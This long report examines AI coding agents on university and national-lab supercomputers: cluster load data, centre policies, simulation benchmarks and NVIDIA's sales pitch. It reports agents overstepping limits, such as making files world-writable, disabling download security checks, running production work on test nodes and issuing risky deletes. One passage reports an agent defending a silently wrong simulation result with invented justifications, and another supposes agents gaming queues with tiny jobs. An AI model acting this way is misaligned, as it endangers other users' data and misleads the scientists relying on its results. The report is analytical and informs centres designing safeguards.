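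People who ran agents made up 19.5% of the observed users but accounted for 55.8% of the jobs, 29.1% of the CPU core-hours and 42.7% of the GPU-hours. Their average job therefore took about a third as much CPU time as everyone else's. The paper sometimes attributes these shares to the agents themselves, but people who run agents may still submit jobs by hand, so it is safer to attribute the shares to the users.

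| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per minute (median) | 3.53 | 0.17 |
| File-reading and editing commands per 100 jobs | 432.7 | 15.4 |
| Status requests to the scheduler per job | 3.18 | 1.87 |
| Share of jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Share of jobs that end within a minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| Time from one trial job to the next (median) | 16.3 minutes | 30.1 minutes |

Agents start 28 times as many file-reading and editing commands per job. They also make 7.9 times as many tree walks per user (listing a directory and everything below it) and 6.7 times as many recursive searches, which look for text in every file in a tree. Lockwood's account of the group's SC26 talk gives the same figure for tree walks, but 49 times for file utilities and 5.9 times for recursive searches. The talk and the paper may use different counting methods.

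The file-command ratio probably exaggerates the difference in load. A person who opens a file in the editor vim and reads it for an hour starts one program. An agent can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so it reads a long file in slices and starts a new program for each. The people in the study used such editors 3.5 times per 100 jobs, and the agents almost never did. The higher counts for tree walks and recursive searches are more worrying, because each of those commands can generate thousands of metadata requests. The researchers counted commands but did not measure how much those commands slowed the file system for other users.

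The scheduler also gets a mass of small requests, because many agents repeatedly check whether a job has finished. Agents send 1.7 times as many status requests per job as people do, and up to 14 times as many among the heaviest users. The study's shares imply that someone who runs an agent also submits about five times as many jobs as someone who doesn't, which works out to roughly nine times as many status requests per user.

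Agents did some things better than people. After a job ran out of memory, they resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people. But what an agent learns from a failure is lost when its session ends. Of the agent users who had failures, 57% had the same failure on at least two separate occasions, typically about nine hours apart.

The monitor also recorded agents making files writable by everyone, turning off security checks on downloads, and running production work on nodes meant for tests. When agents issued a command to delete a directory named by a variable, the variable was empty 3.5% of the time. In the form the agents used, the command then targets the top of the whole file system. Ordinary permissions would protect most files belonging to other people, but not the user's own files or those a group shares.

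Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that people who use agents may differ from those who don't, so agents may not cause every difference between the two groups. For example, a student who submits thousands of small machine-learning jobs may be more likely to adopt Claude Code. The monitor also misses many commands that finish in under a fifth of a second, which affects the ratios if agents run more of them. The labeling fails when an agent runs on a laptop and sends its commands over the network, because no harness appears among the commands' parent processes on the cluster. The data come from one university over less than four weeks in summer, so the shares could be quite different at a national laboratory.

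The researchers think a ban would be hard to enforce, since agents use the same commands as people. They want centres to recognise agents as a separate kind of user, and they suggest changes to the machine:

- The scheduler could notify an agent when a job finishes or fails, which would remove most of the polling.
- Storage servers could run a search themselves and return only the matching lines.
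- A limit on metadata requests would stop one user's search from slowing everyone else's work. Each command starts a new program and one user may run several agents, so it is hard to decide what the limit should apply to.
- A shared memory of past failures would let agents learn from one another's mistakes, provided it kept out private data and expired when the software changed.

The group has not built or tested any of these.

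### Agents arrived before the rules

Other centres had the same experience. Lockwood reports that users had started running Claude Code and Codex on their own, which caught centres off guard. Some of the most sophisticated centres were the least prepared, while some mid-sized ones, whose users tend to have less experience, had dealt with agents the most. He says nobody he spoke to in HPC seemed as ready as industry.

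Lockwood works for VAST Data, and centres that worry about agents overloading their file systems are potential customers. He also chose his sessions in advance and saw only part of the conference. The Harvard data support what he says about file systems, but he based his ranking of centres by readiness on conversations.

Six months earlier, Clapham, of the British genomics centre the Sanger Institute, had asked a mailing list for HPC administrators what to do about agents (*HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?*, 2026). Clapham found the community split between giving agents a completely separate system, refusing them, and going ahead with "hope as a strategy". Many centres have since published rules, and these reflect all three attitudes.

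### Where the agent and its language model run

At the University of Southern California, the coding agent's harness runs on the cluster under the user's account and sends relevant file contents, command output and error messages to the model in the provider's cloud (USC CARC, *AI Coding Agents*, 2026).

Centres disagree about where the harness should run. The harness keeps a process open for days (the median agent process in the Harvard study was 7.5 days old), and login nodes have little capacity to spare. *Agentic Coding Best Practices*, from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, recommends running the agent on a laptop and using the cluster only for jobs. A script kills any agent it finds on the laboratory's Slurm login nodes. Clemson University's *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto* requires users to start agents on a compute node, inside a job. This protects the login nodes, but the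 agent then occupies part of a compute node even while it waits for other jobs, and it stops when its own job reaches the time limit.

NERSC, the US Department of Energy's centre in Berkeley, California, allows agents on the login nodes of its Perlmutter supercomputer as long as they run only small programs there. NERSC's *Getting started with Claude Code on Perlmutter* warns about running Claude Code on a laptop and letting it send commands to Perlmutter itself, which is the arrangement MIT prefers. An agent used this way is indistinguishable from the user and bypasses the safeguards NERSC has set up for agents. MIT's advice keeps load off the shared machines, while NERSC's lets the centre see what the agent is doing, and at present a centre has to give up some of one benefit to get the other.

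*Diamond Agent* (2026) describes a possible solution, a service that operates several supercomputers without staying on a login node or polling Slurm. The agent can request only a fixed set of operations, and ordinary software checks each request against the user's remaining credit, the time limit and the centre's policy. This limits what the agent can do, but a person can predict what the checks will allow.

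A separate problem is that the language model's provider receives whatever the agent reads. Some universities restrict which types of data may go to a model. MIT allows only its own service, Parley, to handle medium-risk data and bars high-risk data from all models. The University of Utah CHPC offers a coding agent with a language model that the centre hosts itself (Qwen3.6 as of May 2026), so prompts can stay on the university's machines.

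Batch queues are poorly suited to hosting a language model. A simulation can wait until nodes are free, run for six hours and stop, but a language model has to be in GPU memory whenever an agent needs its next step. Reloading it after every time limit would interrupt all the agents using it. The centre therefore has to set aside GPUs that simulations can't use, and these sit idle when nobody sends a request. Sharing one model among many users reduces the idle time, since other agents can use it while one waits hours for a simulation to finish.

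Lockwood was surprised by how quickly centres had begun serving AI models to their users, though he found much of the enthusiasm lacked direction. He lists this service, along with security and identity, among the areas where HPC is slowly modernising, and argues that agents are forcing centres to adopt practices that cloud companies settled on years ago.

### Whose account and whose budget

Under nearly all the published rules, an agent acts as its user. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* makes users accountable for everything an agent does, "exactly as if you had typed it yourself". The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, has the same rule. These rules assign responsibility but leave the agent with all of the user's permissions. A person would normally hesitate before deleting a shared dataset, but an agent with that user's permissions can do it in one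 command.

Security systems designed for people also obstruct agents. Logging in to MIT's laboratory from outside requires a second confirmation on the user's phone, which an agent can't give. If it keeps trying, the system blocks its network address for two minutes, then four, then eight. The tenth block lasts 17 hours. The block applies to the address, not the account, so it can also lock out colleagues on the same connection. NERSC issues keys that expire after about 24 hours, so someone has to renew an outside agent's access every day of a campaign like the five-week Toronto search.

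An agent can use up a group's computing allocation while also running up a bill for its language model's tokens. *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NSF NCAR), warns that an assistant can use up core-hours without the user noticing, and asks users to contact the help desk before an agent runs a large experiment. FASRC, which runs the cluster in the Harvard study, doesn't allow personal accounts or API keys (passwords that let a program use a paid service). The study found 127 API keys exposed on that cluster in about three weeks, and anyone who copies such a key may be able to run up charges on it.

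### The limits centres set

The strictest policy covered here is the University of Arizona's *Agentic AI*, which bans agents from submitting jobs independently, running unattended, starting other agents or carrying out "autonomous iterative AI workflows". An agent may still run commands that the user has reviewed and approved.

| Centre | Where agents may work | Who approves jobs | How the centre enforces its rules |
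|---|---|---|---|
| NSF NCAR | Login nodes for light work | The user, one at a time | Instructions for the agent |
| NERSC | Login nodes for small programs | The user, by recommendation | Instructions and some system safeguards |
| USC CARC | Login and compute nodes | The user, at a prompt | Locked settings and a check before each action |
| MIT CSAIL | Preferably a laptop, never the Slurm login nodes | No specific rule | A script that kills agents on those nodes |
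| University of Arizona | No heavy work on login nodes | The user, for every action | Staff can stop agents and jobs |

NCAR's limits on files are the most specific. Under its sample instructions, an agent must not search from the top of any shared directory, must set a depth limit on every search, and must keep each directory below about 2,000 to 3,000 files. It also must not poll in a tight loop, and must show the user every job before submitting it. The user saves these instructions in a text file that the harness loads at the start of each session.

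A language model can ignore such a file, though. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* does not count safeguards that exist only in prompts as human oversight. USC's approach is harder to bypass because its staff installed the permission rules as system files that users can't change, and a small program inspects each command before it runs. It blocks heavy computation on login nodes and destructive commands aimed at another group's data. The staff tested it on hundreds of invented commands and more than sixty real scenarios. But users can still install their own copy of Codex, and USC acknowledges that a firm boundary would also need network and password controls.

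Some limits apply to everyone on a login node. A laboratory at Oak Ridge caps each user's memory there at 1.5 gibibytes, which is too little to run a popular code editor with extensions (ExCL, 2026).

Requiring approval for each job conflicts with NVIDIA's pitch more than any other rule. At one minute each, approving the Toronto search's 13,712 jobs would have taken about 29 eight-hour days, and the campaign contained only 25 weekdays. One approval can cover a script that submits hundreds of jobs, but the user then has to understand everything the script might do. NERSC also warns of approval fatigue, where people see so many requests that they stop reading them. It suggests a sandbox where the agent can work freely but must ask before acting outside it. That seems more practical than approving every command, but the sandbox also needs a cap on computing time if the agent can submit jobs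 from inside it.

### Queues and quick answers

Before a long run, an agent usually submits several short trials to check that the program starts and the settings make sense. Each trial may need only a minute of computing, but the agent can't continue until it ends. If ten trials each wait 20 minutes in the queue, the agent loses more than three hours before the real simulation begins. *Toward Agentic HPC* (2026) lists long queues among the reasons that simulations remain hard to automate.

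Centres already have some ways to start short jobs quickly. Most schedulers backfill, fitting short jobs into gaps between larger ones. NCAR's qcmd command sends a single task to a development queue and waits for the result, so an agent can use it almost like an ordinary command. Many clusters also reserve a few nodes for tests. At Harvard, 1.07% of the agents' jobs went to such nodes, compared with 0.29% of people's.

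Faster service for trials also gives agents a reason to label every job a trial. Zheng and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that cuts a long simulation into five-minute pieces, saves its progress after each one and keeps jumping the queue. An agent could do this without malice if it had learned that short jobs start sooner. A cap on each group's total trial time would limit this queue-jumping.

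### What a faster GPU leaves untouched

Many of these delays don't depend on GPU speed. A metadata server handles the same number of requests whichever chip is in the compute nodes, and an agent still can't confirm a login on someone's phone. Faster simulations could add to the load, because the agent would get each result sooner and then search the files, submit another job and check its status.

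The Harvard figures allow a rough estimate of how much a faster chip would speed up the trial stage. The median agent job ran for 193 seconds. If all of that were GPU work, a chip three times as fast would save 129 seconds and cut the median time from one trial to the next from 16.3 minutes to about 14.2, making the loop 1.15 times as fast. The estimate is rough because the two medians cover different sets of jobs. A long production run would gain far more.

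The queue itself is a better argument for NVIDIA. If a centre replaces its GPUs with the same number of faster ones and users submit the same jobs, the queue gets shorter. In the simplest mathematical model, with one machine and jobs that arrive at random, the average wait is

S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where S is the average length of a job and ρ is the share of time the machine is busy. With one-hour jobs and a machine that is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is nine hours. A machine three times as fast finishes each job in 20 minutes and is busy only 30% of the time, so the wait drops to under nine minutes.

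But NVIDIA's pitch assumes that agents will submit many more simulations. If they submit three times as many, the faster machine is again busy 90% of the time and the average wait is three hours. If they submit 3.3 times as many, it is busy 99% of the time and the wait rises to 33 hours, longer than before the upgrade. Real centres run many jobs side by side and limit how many each group can submit, so the numbers would differ, but waits would still grow very quickly as a machine approaches full use. Whether a faster chip shortens the queue therefore depends on allocations and fair limits on agents.

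Many jobs don't fully use their GPUs. In the Harvard data, which here cover both agents' and people's jobs, only 21% of jobs made heavy use of both the GPU's arithmetic units and its memory, while 44% made little use of either. For much of that 44%, a chip with more cores would mostly add idle cores. Letting several such jobs share a GPU, or helping agents request a smaller one, could free capacity without new hardware.

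NVIDIA could help with some of this through Slurm, for instance by adding the job notifications that the Harvard researchers propose. Centres could use these notifications on machines they already own.

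## Whether agents that run simulations produce sound science

Tests from 2026 suggest that agents reproduce simple simulations correctly most of the time and harder ones less than a third of the time. Many of the wrong answers come from runs that finish without an error message.

### How often agents get a simulation right

*MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 problems in molecular dynamics. This method calculates the forces between atoms, moves each atom a tiny distance and repeats these steps many thousands or millions of times. Researchers use it to predict properties such as the density of a polymer or how fast ions spread through a liquid. The agents received the starting files and a description of each simulation. They had to write the scripts, run the simulation in LAMMPS or GROMACS (two widely used programs) and report the requested quantities. An agent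 solved a problem only if every number fell within a set tolerance of the value from an expert's simulation.

The researchers tried three harnesses, each with four language models. The best combination, the OpenHands harness with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, solved 69% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and 30% of the hard ones. Easy problems involve quantities such as temperature or pressure, which the simulation program prints anyway. Hard ones may need a special procedure, such as stretching a material to measure its stiffness. Four PhD students and a master's student each simulated ten of the systems from the same files, and all 95 of their results agreed with the references.

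The whole project cost about $4,000 for at least 2,400 attempts, or less than $2 each.

The models correctly answered between 80% and 90% of the multiple-choice questions that the researchers wrote about the same problems, but had trouble combining that knowledge into a working simulation. In LAMMPS, 47% of the error messages came from commands that were valid individually but didn't form a complete and consistent simulation, compared with 28% from syntax mistakes. The agents rarely made up an answer.

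The stronger models' failures were more troubling because more of them were wrong answers from simulations that ran without errors. These made up 38% of failures for GPT 5.5 and 22% for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 6% and 1% for the two weaker models, mostly because the weaker models seldom got a simulation to run without errors. Opus 4.8 solved 30% of the hard problems. If the 22% also applies to its failures on those problems, then 100 hard problems would produce 30 right answers and about 15 wrong answers from runs without errors. A scientist who trusted every such run would be wrong about a third of the time.

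Some of these errors happened after the simulation. When the researchers gave two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, correct simulation output for 50 problems and asked only for the final quantities, the models still failed on 28% of the problems.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so scores on this test would probably be higher today, though they are unlikely to be near 100%. Torres (2026), in *No. 023*, reports an August result from Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks that working researchers in five fields contributed from their own projects. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, passed about 30%. Those tasks cover research work in general, so the score isn't directly comparable to the molecular dynamics results.

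Agents have had much higher pass rates in other tests, usually with easier problems or a looser definition of success. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) cites pass rates of 80% to 85% for two earlier agents that operated OpenFOAM, a widely used fluid dynamics simulator, and 93% for a third agent on heat transfer and mechanics. Most of those problems involved only one kind of physics, and the typical errors stopped the program, so an agent could see them and try again.

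*PDE-Agents* (2026) reports a 97.8% success rate over 1,369 runs of a program for heat and similar problems. The average simulation took 2.5 seconds, and 59% of the runs came from an automated parameter sweep. The paper lists the success rate with retries and running times, which measure how smoothly the software runs. The rate is useful for judging whether the software works, but it can't be compared with a score based on an expert's answers.

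*Autonomous Quantum Simulation through Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a high score on a stricter test. Agents simulated three quantum systems: a set of interacting spins, a small system in contact with its surroundings, and retinal, the molecule in the eye that changes shape when it absorbs light. A perfect score required correct science and figures good enough to publish. A team of agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2 with reference material got a perfect score in 87% of runs. In the basic set-up, every run on retinal had programming errors that made the results wrong.

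Preparation by a specialist probably helps a lot more than switching from one coding agent to another. Kumar and colleagues found that the choice of harness made almost no difference, but they compared general-purpose harnesses, while the quantum researchers supplied material for the specific task.

The way an agent works also affects how it fails. *HALO* (2026) sorts 348 failures in designing nanophotonic devices, which control light with structures smaller than its wavelength. Agents that wrote their own code had coding, tool and file errors in 43% of their failed cases, while a fixed workflow had none. Yet with a strong model, the code-writing agents also had the highest success rate. Timeouts and unfinished evaluations accounted for 26% to 29% of failures in each of the three designs, and a faster chip could plausibly prevent some of those.

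### Runs that finish with the wrong answer

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes Paimon, an agent for simulating atoms, and sorts the agent's errors into three kinds. Benign errors do little harm, loud errors stop the simulation, and silent errors spoil the result without leaving any sign in the output. The paper's example of a silent error is a time step of 3 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) where the simulation needs 1.

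A simple model shows how a time step can do this. Two atoms joined by a spring vibrate once every T = 10 femtoseconds, roughly the period of the bond between hydrogen and oxygen in water. The simulation uses the Verlet method, the usual way of moving atoms forward in molecular dynamics, with a time step of Δt. A thermostat, which is a routine that adjusts the atoms' speeds, holds them at the correct temperature. The energy stored in the stretched spring then comes out too large by a factor of

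1 / (1 − (πΔt/T)²)

| Time step (femtoseconds) | Energy in the spring, relative to the correct value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 8.9 |
| 3.2 | grows without limit, so the run crashes |

With a time step of 3.2 femtoseconds, the run fails with an error message that the agent can read and respond to by shortening the step. At 3 femtoseconds, the run finishes and logs the right temperature, even though the bond holds about nine times too much energy. Anything the agent then calculates from that energy, such as how much heat the material can store, is wrong.

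A program can't simply reject every 3-femtosecond step, because the right value depends on the material. The fastest vibration in a copper crystal takes more than 100 femtoseconds, so the same step would cause an error of about half a per cent. Many simulations of water hold the bonds to hydrogen rigid to allow longer steps. A specialist knows which case applies, but the agent has to work it out from a description that may not mention vibrations.

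Coarse grids and wrong boundary conditions can cause errors that are just as hard to notice. If an agent simulates a cooling fin on a computer chip and treats the fin's outer surface as perfectly insulated, the heat cannot escape. The solver will still produce a smooth temperature map and predict that the chip overheats.

*False Summit and Silent Drift* examines simulations that combine several kinds of physics, and finds an error in how agents wrote the equations for a substance carried by a flow. The equations didn't conserve the substance. For example, if the program calculates that 2 grams a second leave one cell but only 1 gram a second arrives in the next, 1 gram disappears every second. The concentration falls as if a chemical reaction were using up the substance, which may be what the scientist expected to see.

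The same paper found that the agent then defended the wrong result with physically plausible explanations. When questioned further, it gave more elaborate justifications instead of correcting the result. Asking an agent whether it is sure is therefore a poor check, especially for newcomers. They stand to gain most from an agent because they can't set up the simulation themselves, but they also can't tell a good physical argument from a bad one.

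*Reliability by Architecture* (2026) lists related problems, including repairs that break working parts of the input. The paper recommends leaving interpretation to the language model and using ordinary code to build the input, do calculations and run checks. The Toronto group similarly let only a fixed program enter lifetimes in the record.

### What the checks cost

Computational scientists had ways of catching silent errors long before they had agents. Each check has blind spots, so careful researchers use several.

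| Check | How it works | What it can miss | Extra simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation law | Add up mass or energy before and after | A wrong material or boundary temperature | Almost none |
| Known solution | Run a case with a published answer | Mistakes that occur only in the new case | One run, usually small |
| Convergence test | Change the grid or time step and compare results | Wrong equations, which converge to a wrong answer | From about 3% to 32 times the original run |
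| Second method | Repeat the calculation with a different program or theory | Assumptions that both methods share | At least one more full run |
| Laboratory measurement | Make the thing and measure it | Faults in the sample or instrument | None, but days to months of work |

The range for convergence tests is wide because the test can use either a finer or a coarser grid. In the three-dimensional heat calculation from the start, halving the cell width takes 32 times as much work, and doubling it takes a thirty-second as much. Suppose the original run predicts a peak temperature of 403 degrees and a run with cells twice as wide predicts 412. The error is roughly proportional to the square of the cell width, so the coarser run has about four times the original error, and the 9-degree difference between the runs is about three times the original error. The original run is therefore about 3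 degrees too high, and the true answer is close to 400.

That check takes about 3% more computing. If an error of 3 degrees is too large, the scientist needs a finer grid. A chip that is three times as fast allows cells only 20% narrower in the same running time, which reduces the error to about 2 degrees. A finer grid would not correct the result for the fin with the wrong boundary condition.

Agents are easier to judge on problems with known solutions. *MarkovSim* (2026) tests an agent for structural engineering on six problems with published answers, such as standard cases that engineers use to check their software. The researchers ran each problem three times in separate sessions because language models don't do the same thing every time. In their experience, results from sound structural models fell well within the accepted range, and results from faulty ones missed it by a wide margin.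 Repeating the runs is also a fairly demanding test of reliability, because an agent that is right 80% of the time gets all three independent runs right only 51% of the time.

New research has no published answer to compare with, so the agent has to combine the other checks and decide when a result is good enough, taking into account how much computing it uses. *SimulCost* (2026) scores agents on 12 physics simulators for both success and the computing they use, and compares them with Bayesian optimisation and with trying every setting. Without the computing measure, the benchmark would reward an agent for repeating a simulation until it happened to find the right settings. It also has to measure success, because scoring computing alone would push the agent towards skipping its convergence tests.

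Paimon describes a way to catch some errors that uses less computing because it works before any simulation starts. It generates scripts repeatedly from the same prompt, and a language model checks each one against yes-or-no questions, such as whether the time step is 1 femtosecond. This works well when an expert has written the questions, but it can't catch mistakes the expert didn't think of.

### From a simulation to a discovery

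The most convincing evidence for agentic HPC would be for an agent to predict a new material from simulations and for a laboratory to then make it and find the predicted property. The Toronto search has produced only a prediction, an iodine salt that has not been tested. The search's model was far enough off on the original salt that there is a real chance the ranking won't hold up.

AI companies have announced discoveries by agents, but these don't settle whether agents that run simulations produce sound science. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), Anthropic said on 23 September that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. The article reports doubts about calling the system the discoverer, since new knowledge usually comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools. For NVIDIA's argument, it matters more how much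 simulation contributed, because agents that find a pattern in existing data would gain nothing from a chip like Rubin HPC.

Torres describes an August paper in which Google's agents ran complete research cycles and operated physical laboratory equipment. The discovery Torres mentions from it is a way to improve language models' answers at the time of use, which Google tested on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. A computer can check this software result quickly, while a new magnet or drug takes much longer.

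Reproducing published work is an easier way to test agents, because the answer already exists. In a talk on OpenAI's forum, a researcher describes agents that download papers from US Department of Energy laboratories, find or write the code, run the jobs and score how closely the results match. The agents did much better with papers that had open code, public data and manageable computing needs, only the last of which concerns hardware. A match shows only that the agent followed the method correctly, because reproducing a flawed paper gives the same flawed result.

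Laboratory work would probably take up much of the time needed to make and confirm a discovery. The Toronto campaign ran for five weeks. If making and measuring the best salts took another eight, the project would last 13 weeks. Even if simulation filled all five weeks of the campaign, making it three times as fast would shorten the project only to 9.7 weeks. Doubling the speed of the laboratory work instead would shorten it to nine.

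Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Google benefits if people believe that wave is coming, but its researchers are also pointing to a limit on their own product, one that applies to the Toronto salts too.

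### NVIDIA's own chip engineering

NVIDIA also uses AI and simulation to design its chips. Costa told journalists in July that AI helps engineers explore far more design alternatives, and that accelerated computing makes detailed simulation and validation "fast enough to repeat". Burt (2026), in *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents*, reports that engineers still check against the physics and the design rules, and do so more often.

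Chip design suits agents better than most science because engineers can prove some designs correct. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and testing a billion of them every second would take 585 years. A formal verification program instead proves that the circuit gives the right sum for every pair. If an agent proposes a smaller circuit with a mistake in it, the program finds a pair that gives the wrong sum, and the agent can try again without an engineer looking at the design.

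Formal proofs, though, cover only the properties that engineers write down, and not the physical side of a chip. Heat, power and the mechanical stress in a package still need approximate simulations, which have the same silent errors as simulations elsewhere. Costa stresses that these parts affect one another, so a design with correct logic may still run too hot.

The computing in this example is also quite different from what Rubin HPC offers. NVIDIA is using its Vera CPUs for chip simulation, formal verification and physical layout, including work on Rosa, its next CPU, due in 2028. In NVIDIA's early tests, Vera ran two leading verification programs 1.5 times as fast as AMD's Epyc processors. Those tests measured CPU speed, and Costa gave no figure for how many bugs agents find or how many weeks they save. The design software companies Cadence and Synopsys are adding agents to their products,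 so independent customers may eventually publish such figures.

### Science per joule

Two days after NVIDIA announced Rubin HPC, its *Connecting Energy Use to Scientific Output with Science per Joule* (2026) proposed a way to compare how much scientific work computers do for the energy they use. The measure differs by field. For molecular dynamics it is atom-timesteps per joule, and simulating a million atoms for 1,000 time steps counts as a billion atom-timesteps. For climate models it is simulated days per joule, and for AI models that predict protein structures it is predictions per kilojoule.

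Measuring simulation work per joule builds on older measures of the energy needed to finish a calculation. For a centre with a fixed power supply, it is a better guide than a chip's peak speed. NVIDIA ran four LAMMPS simulations on 72 GB200-generation GPUs and on 72 older H100s. The newer system completed 9% to 17% more atom-timesteps per joule. In a climate model with cells about 5 kilometres wide, it simulated about 20% more days per joule with 40% fewer GPUs, in nearly the same time.

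Those gains are modest next to the speedups in NVIDIA's marketing, which makes the post more believable. The post's measurements cover the whole computer system but leave out cooling, setting up the run, and reading and writing files.

The measure counts completed work, whether or not the result is correct. The simulation with the 3-femtosecond step does the same number of atom-timesteps per joule as the correct one. Simulated days per joule could be a worse measure, because a model with time steps three times as long covers about three times as many days for the same energy. NVIDIA runs the same workload on both machines, so its comparison between chips is fair. But the measure would be misleading as a target for agents, because they can change the workload.

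Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) describes a study that used a similar "science-per-energy" measure. On NVIDIA GPUs, the study found energy savings of 6% to 25% in a materials program and up to 45% in an astrophysics program. It attributes the lack of similar savings on AMD hardware to differences in how the chips handle mixed precision, in which part of a calculation uses fewer bits. Accuracy has to stay fixed in such comparisons because energy savings are worthwhile only if the results remain accurate enough.

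For agents, a better measure would be

correct results per joule = (number of runs × share that are correct) / (energy for simulations, checks and the language model)

Suppose an agent runs 100 simulations that use 1 kilowatt-hour each, and 30 give correct results, or 0.30 per kilowatt-hour. A chip that does 20% more work for the same energy would raise this to 0.36. Adding checks on the old chip would raise it to 0.40 if they increased energy use by 50% but raised the number of correct results to 60. The checks would also give the scientist better grounds for deciding which results to trust. These numbers are invented, but a centre could measure the real ones using problems with known answers.

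### How much computing validated science needs

Burke (2026), research director at the analyst firm Futurum, concludes in *SC26* that AI for science will run on "right-sized" computers, because scientific targets are narrow, results need validation, and there are limits on building gigawatt-scale data centres. The first two reasons fit the evidence here fairly well. For example, a laboratory that can test ten candidates a week gains little from a list that grows by thousands.

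More screening still helps a little, because a longer list has better candidates at the top. Suppose the candidates' true quality follows a bell curve and has a correlation r with their simulated scores. If an agent picks the candidate with the highest simulated score, that candidate's true quality is on average r × 3.24 standard deviations above the mean for a list of 1,000, and r × 3.54 for a list of 3,000. With r = 0.5, tripling the number of simulations raises this average from 1.62 to 1.77. Improving the simulations until r = 0.6 raises it to 1.94 with the original 1,000 candidates.

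However, better simulations can take much more computing, which is the basis of the strongest case for a faster chip. The most widely used version of coupled cluster, the accurate chemistry method that NVIDIA tested with emulated FP64, takes about 128 times as long when the molecule doubles in size. Using finer grids or checking results with independent methods also takes more computing. The need for validation is therefore part of the case for bigger machines, provided centres use the extra capacity for accuracy and checks.

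Checking the work of other agents also requires computing. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories let 936 agents write and review studies for 12 weeks. The agents were reliable reviewers when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas. Most of the studies involved language models small enough to make running the code practical. Repeating a simulation that took 10,000 GPU-hours would take a reviewer another 10,000 GPU-hours.

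More computing can shorten a search. Stevens (2026) reports in *Molecular discovery speeds up at Texas A&M supercomputing* that molecular discovery now takes a week on the university's supercomputers, down from five months, a speedup of about 20 times. This saves the chemists a lot of time, but it doesn't measure how many more of the molecules work.

For agents in particular, the evidence that more computing improves results is weak so far. Kumar and colleagues raised the time limit from 300 to 600 seconds on 50 problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's performance improved by only 4%. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tests agents on entire research projects, also concludes that computing is not the bottleneck. A longer limit might help more in nanophotonics, where over a quarter of the failures were timeouts or unfinished evaluations. But extra time won't alert an agent that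 has chosen the wrong forces between atoms, so a person or some check has to catch the mistake.

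## How the pitch serves NVIDIA's business

NVIDIA earns money when laboratories buy its computers, whether or not agents do good science on them. It first used the language of agents to sell to companies that run AI data centres, a much larger group of customers, and started using it to sell to scientists a few months later.

### The message through 2026

On 16 March, at its conference in San Jose, NVIDIA presented Vera Rubin as a platform for AI agents. NVIDIA (2026) offered seven chips and five kinds of rack to "AI factories", its term for data centres that train and run AI models, and did not mention scientific simulation. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the platform. For one of the racks, NVIDIA promised up to ten times "more revenue opportunity" from the largest models.

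In this plan, the platform's CPU, Vera, was meant to run the code that AI agents write. Each agent needs a sandbox for this, and a company that trains agents needs thousands of sandboxes at once. Sandboxes run mostly on CPUs, so NVIDIA designed a rack that holds 256 Vera chips. According to Hartware's *Supermicro präsentiert flüssigkeitsgekühltes NVIDIA Vera CPU-Rack mit 256 CPUs für Agentic AI* (2026), Supermicro's version supports 22,500 sandboxes, about one for each of its 22,528 cores. NVIDIA launched Vera as "purpose-built for agentic AI", although it also listed national laboratories among the planned users.

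At the supercomputing conference in Hamburg in June, NVIDIA described the same platform as "designed for the era of agents" and listed climate modelling, fluid dynamics and quantum chemistry as its uses. NVIDIA's Dion Harris said that Los Alamos would have the first agentic AI supercomputers.

That is hard to defend as a technical claim. Los Alamos's research agent, URSA, helps scientists suggest hypotheses, plan experiments, run simulations and analyse results. NVIDIA notes that URSA already runs on Venado, a supercomputer the laboratory installed in 2024. The agents that Argonne and Oak Ridge have tested run on Aurora and Frontier, which use Intel and AMD GPUs. Any supercomputer that lets an agent submit jobs can do agentic HPC, so the label describes what a laboratory plans to do with a machine more than how the machine works.

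In July, NVIDIA added its scientific libraries to the Agent Toolkit. La Rocco, in *Chipdesign und Engineering*, saw this as part of an effort to link the company's CPU, AI and software strategies more closely.

By 5 November, NVIDIA was back to selling Vera to AI data centres. *Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds* (Coutand, 2026) compares it with x86 CPUs, the type Intel and AMD make. Coutand reports that Vera supports 1.6 times as many agents per watt as the fastest x86 chip and runs agents twice as fast as the most energy-efficient one. Each comparison uses the x86 chip that is weaker on that measure. A buyer would also want to know how much faster Vera is than the fastest x86 chip, but Coutand gives no figure and describes Vera's speed only as "industry-leading".

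Eleven days later at SC26, NVIDIA promoted the same CPU for climate models, molecular simulations and "agentic science".

### The SC26 products and their customers

Rubin HPC was one of several products that NVIDIA promoted at the conference, and they serve quite different customers.

| Product | Main customer | What it would run |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin HPC | Centres with GPU-ready simulations | Simulation and data analysis, from 2028 |
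| Rack of 192 Vera CPUs | Centres with programs that run only on CPUs | Older climate, fluid and molecular codes |
| DGX Spark developer kit | Single researchers and small groups | Language models and agents on a desk |
| Nemotron for Science | Laboratories that build their own agents | A scientific language model |
| Platform with IBM and Fermilab | Laboratories that develop quantum computers | Quantum and conventional calculations together |

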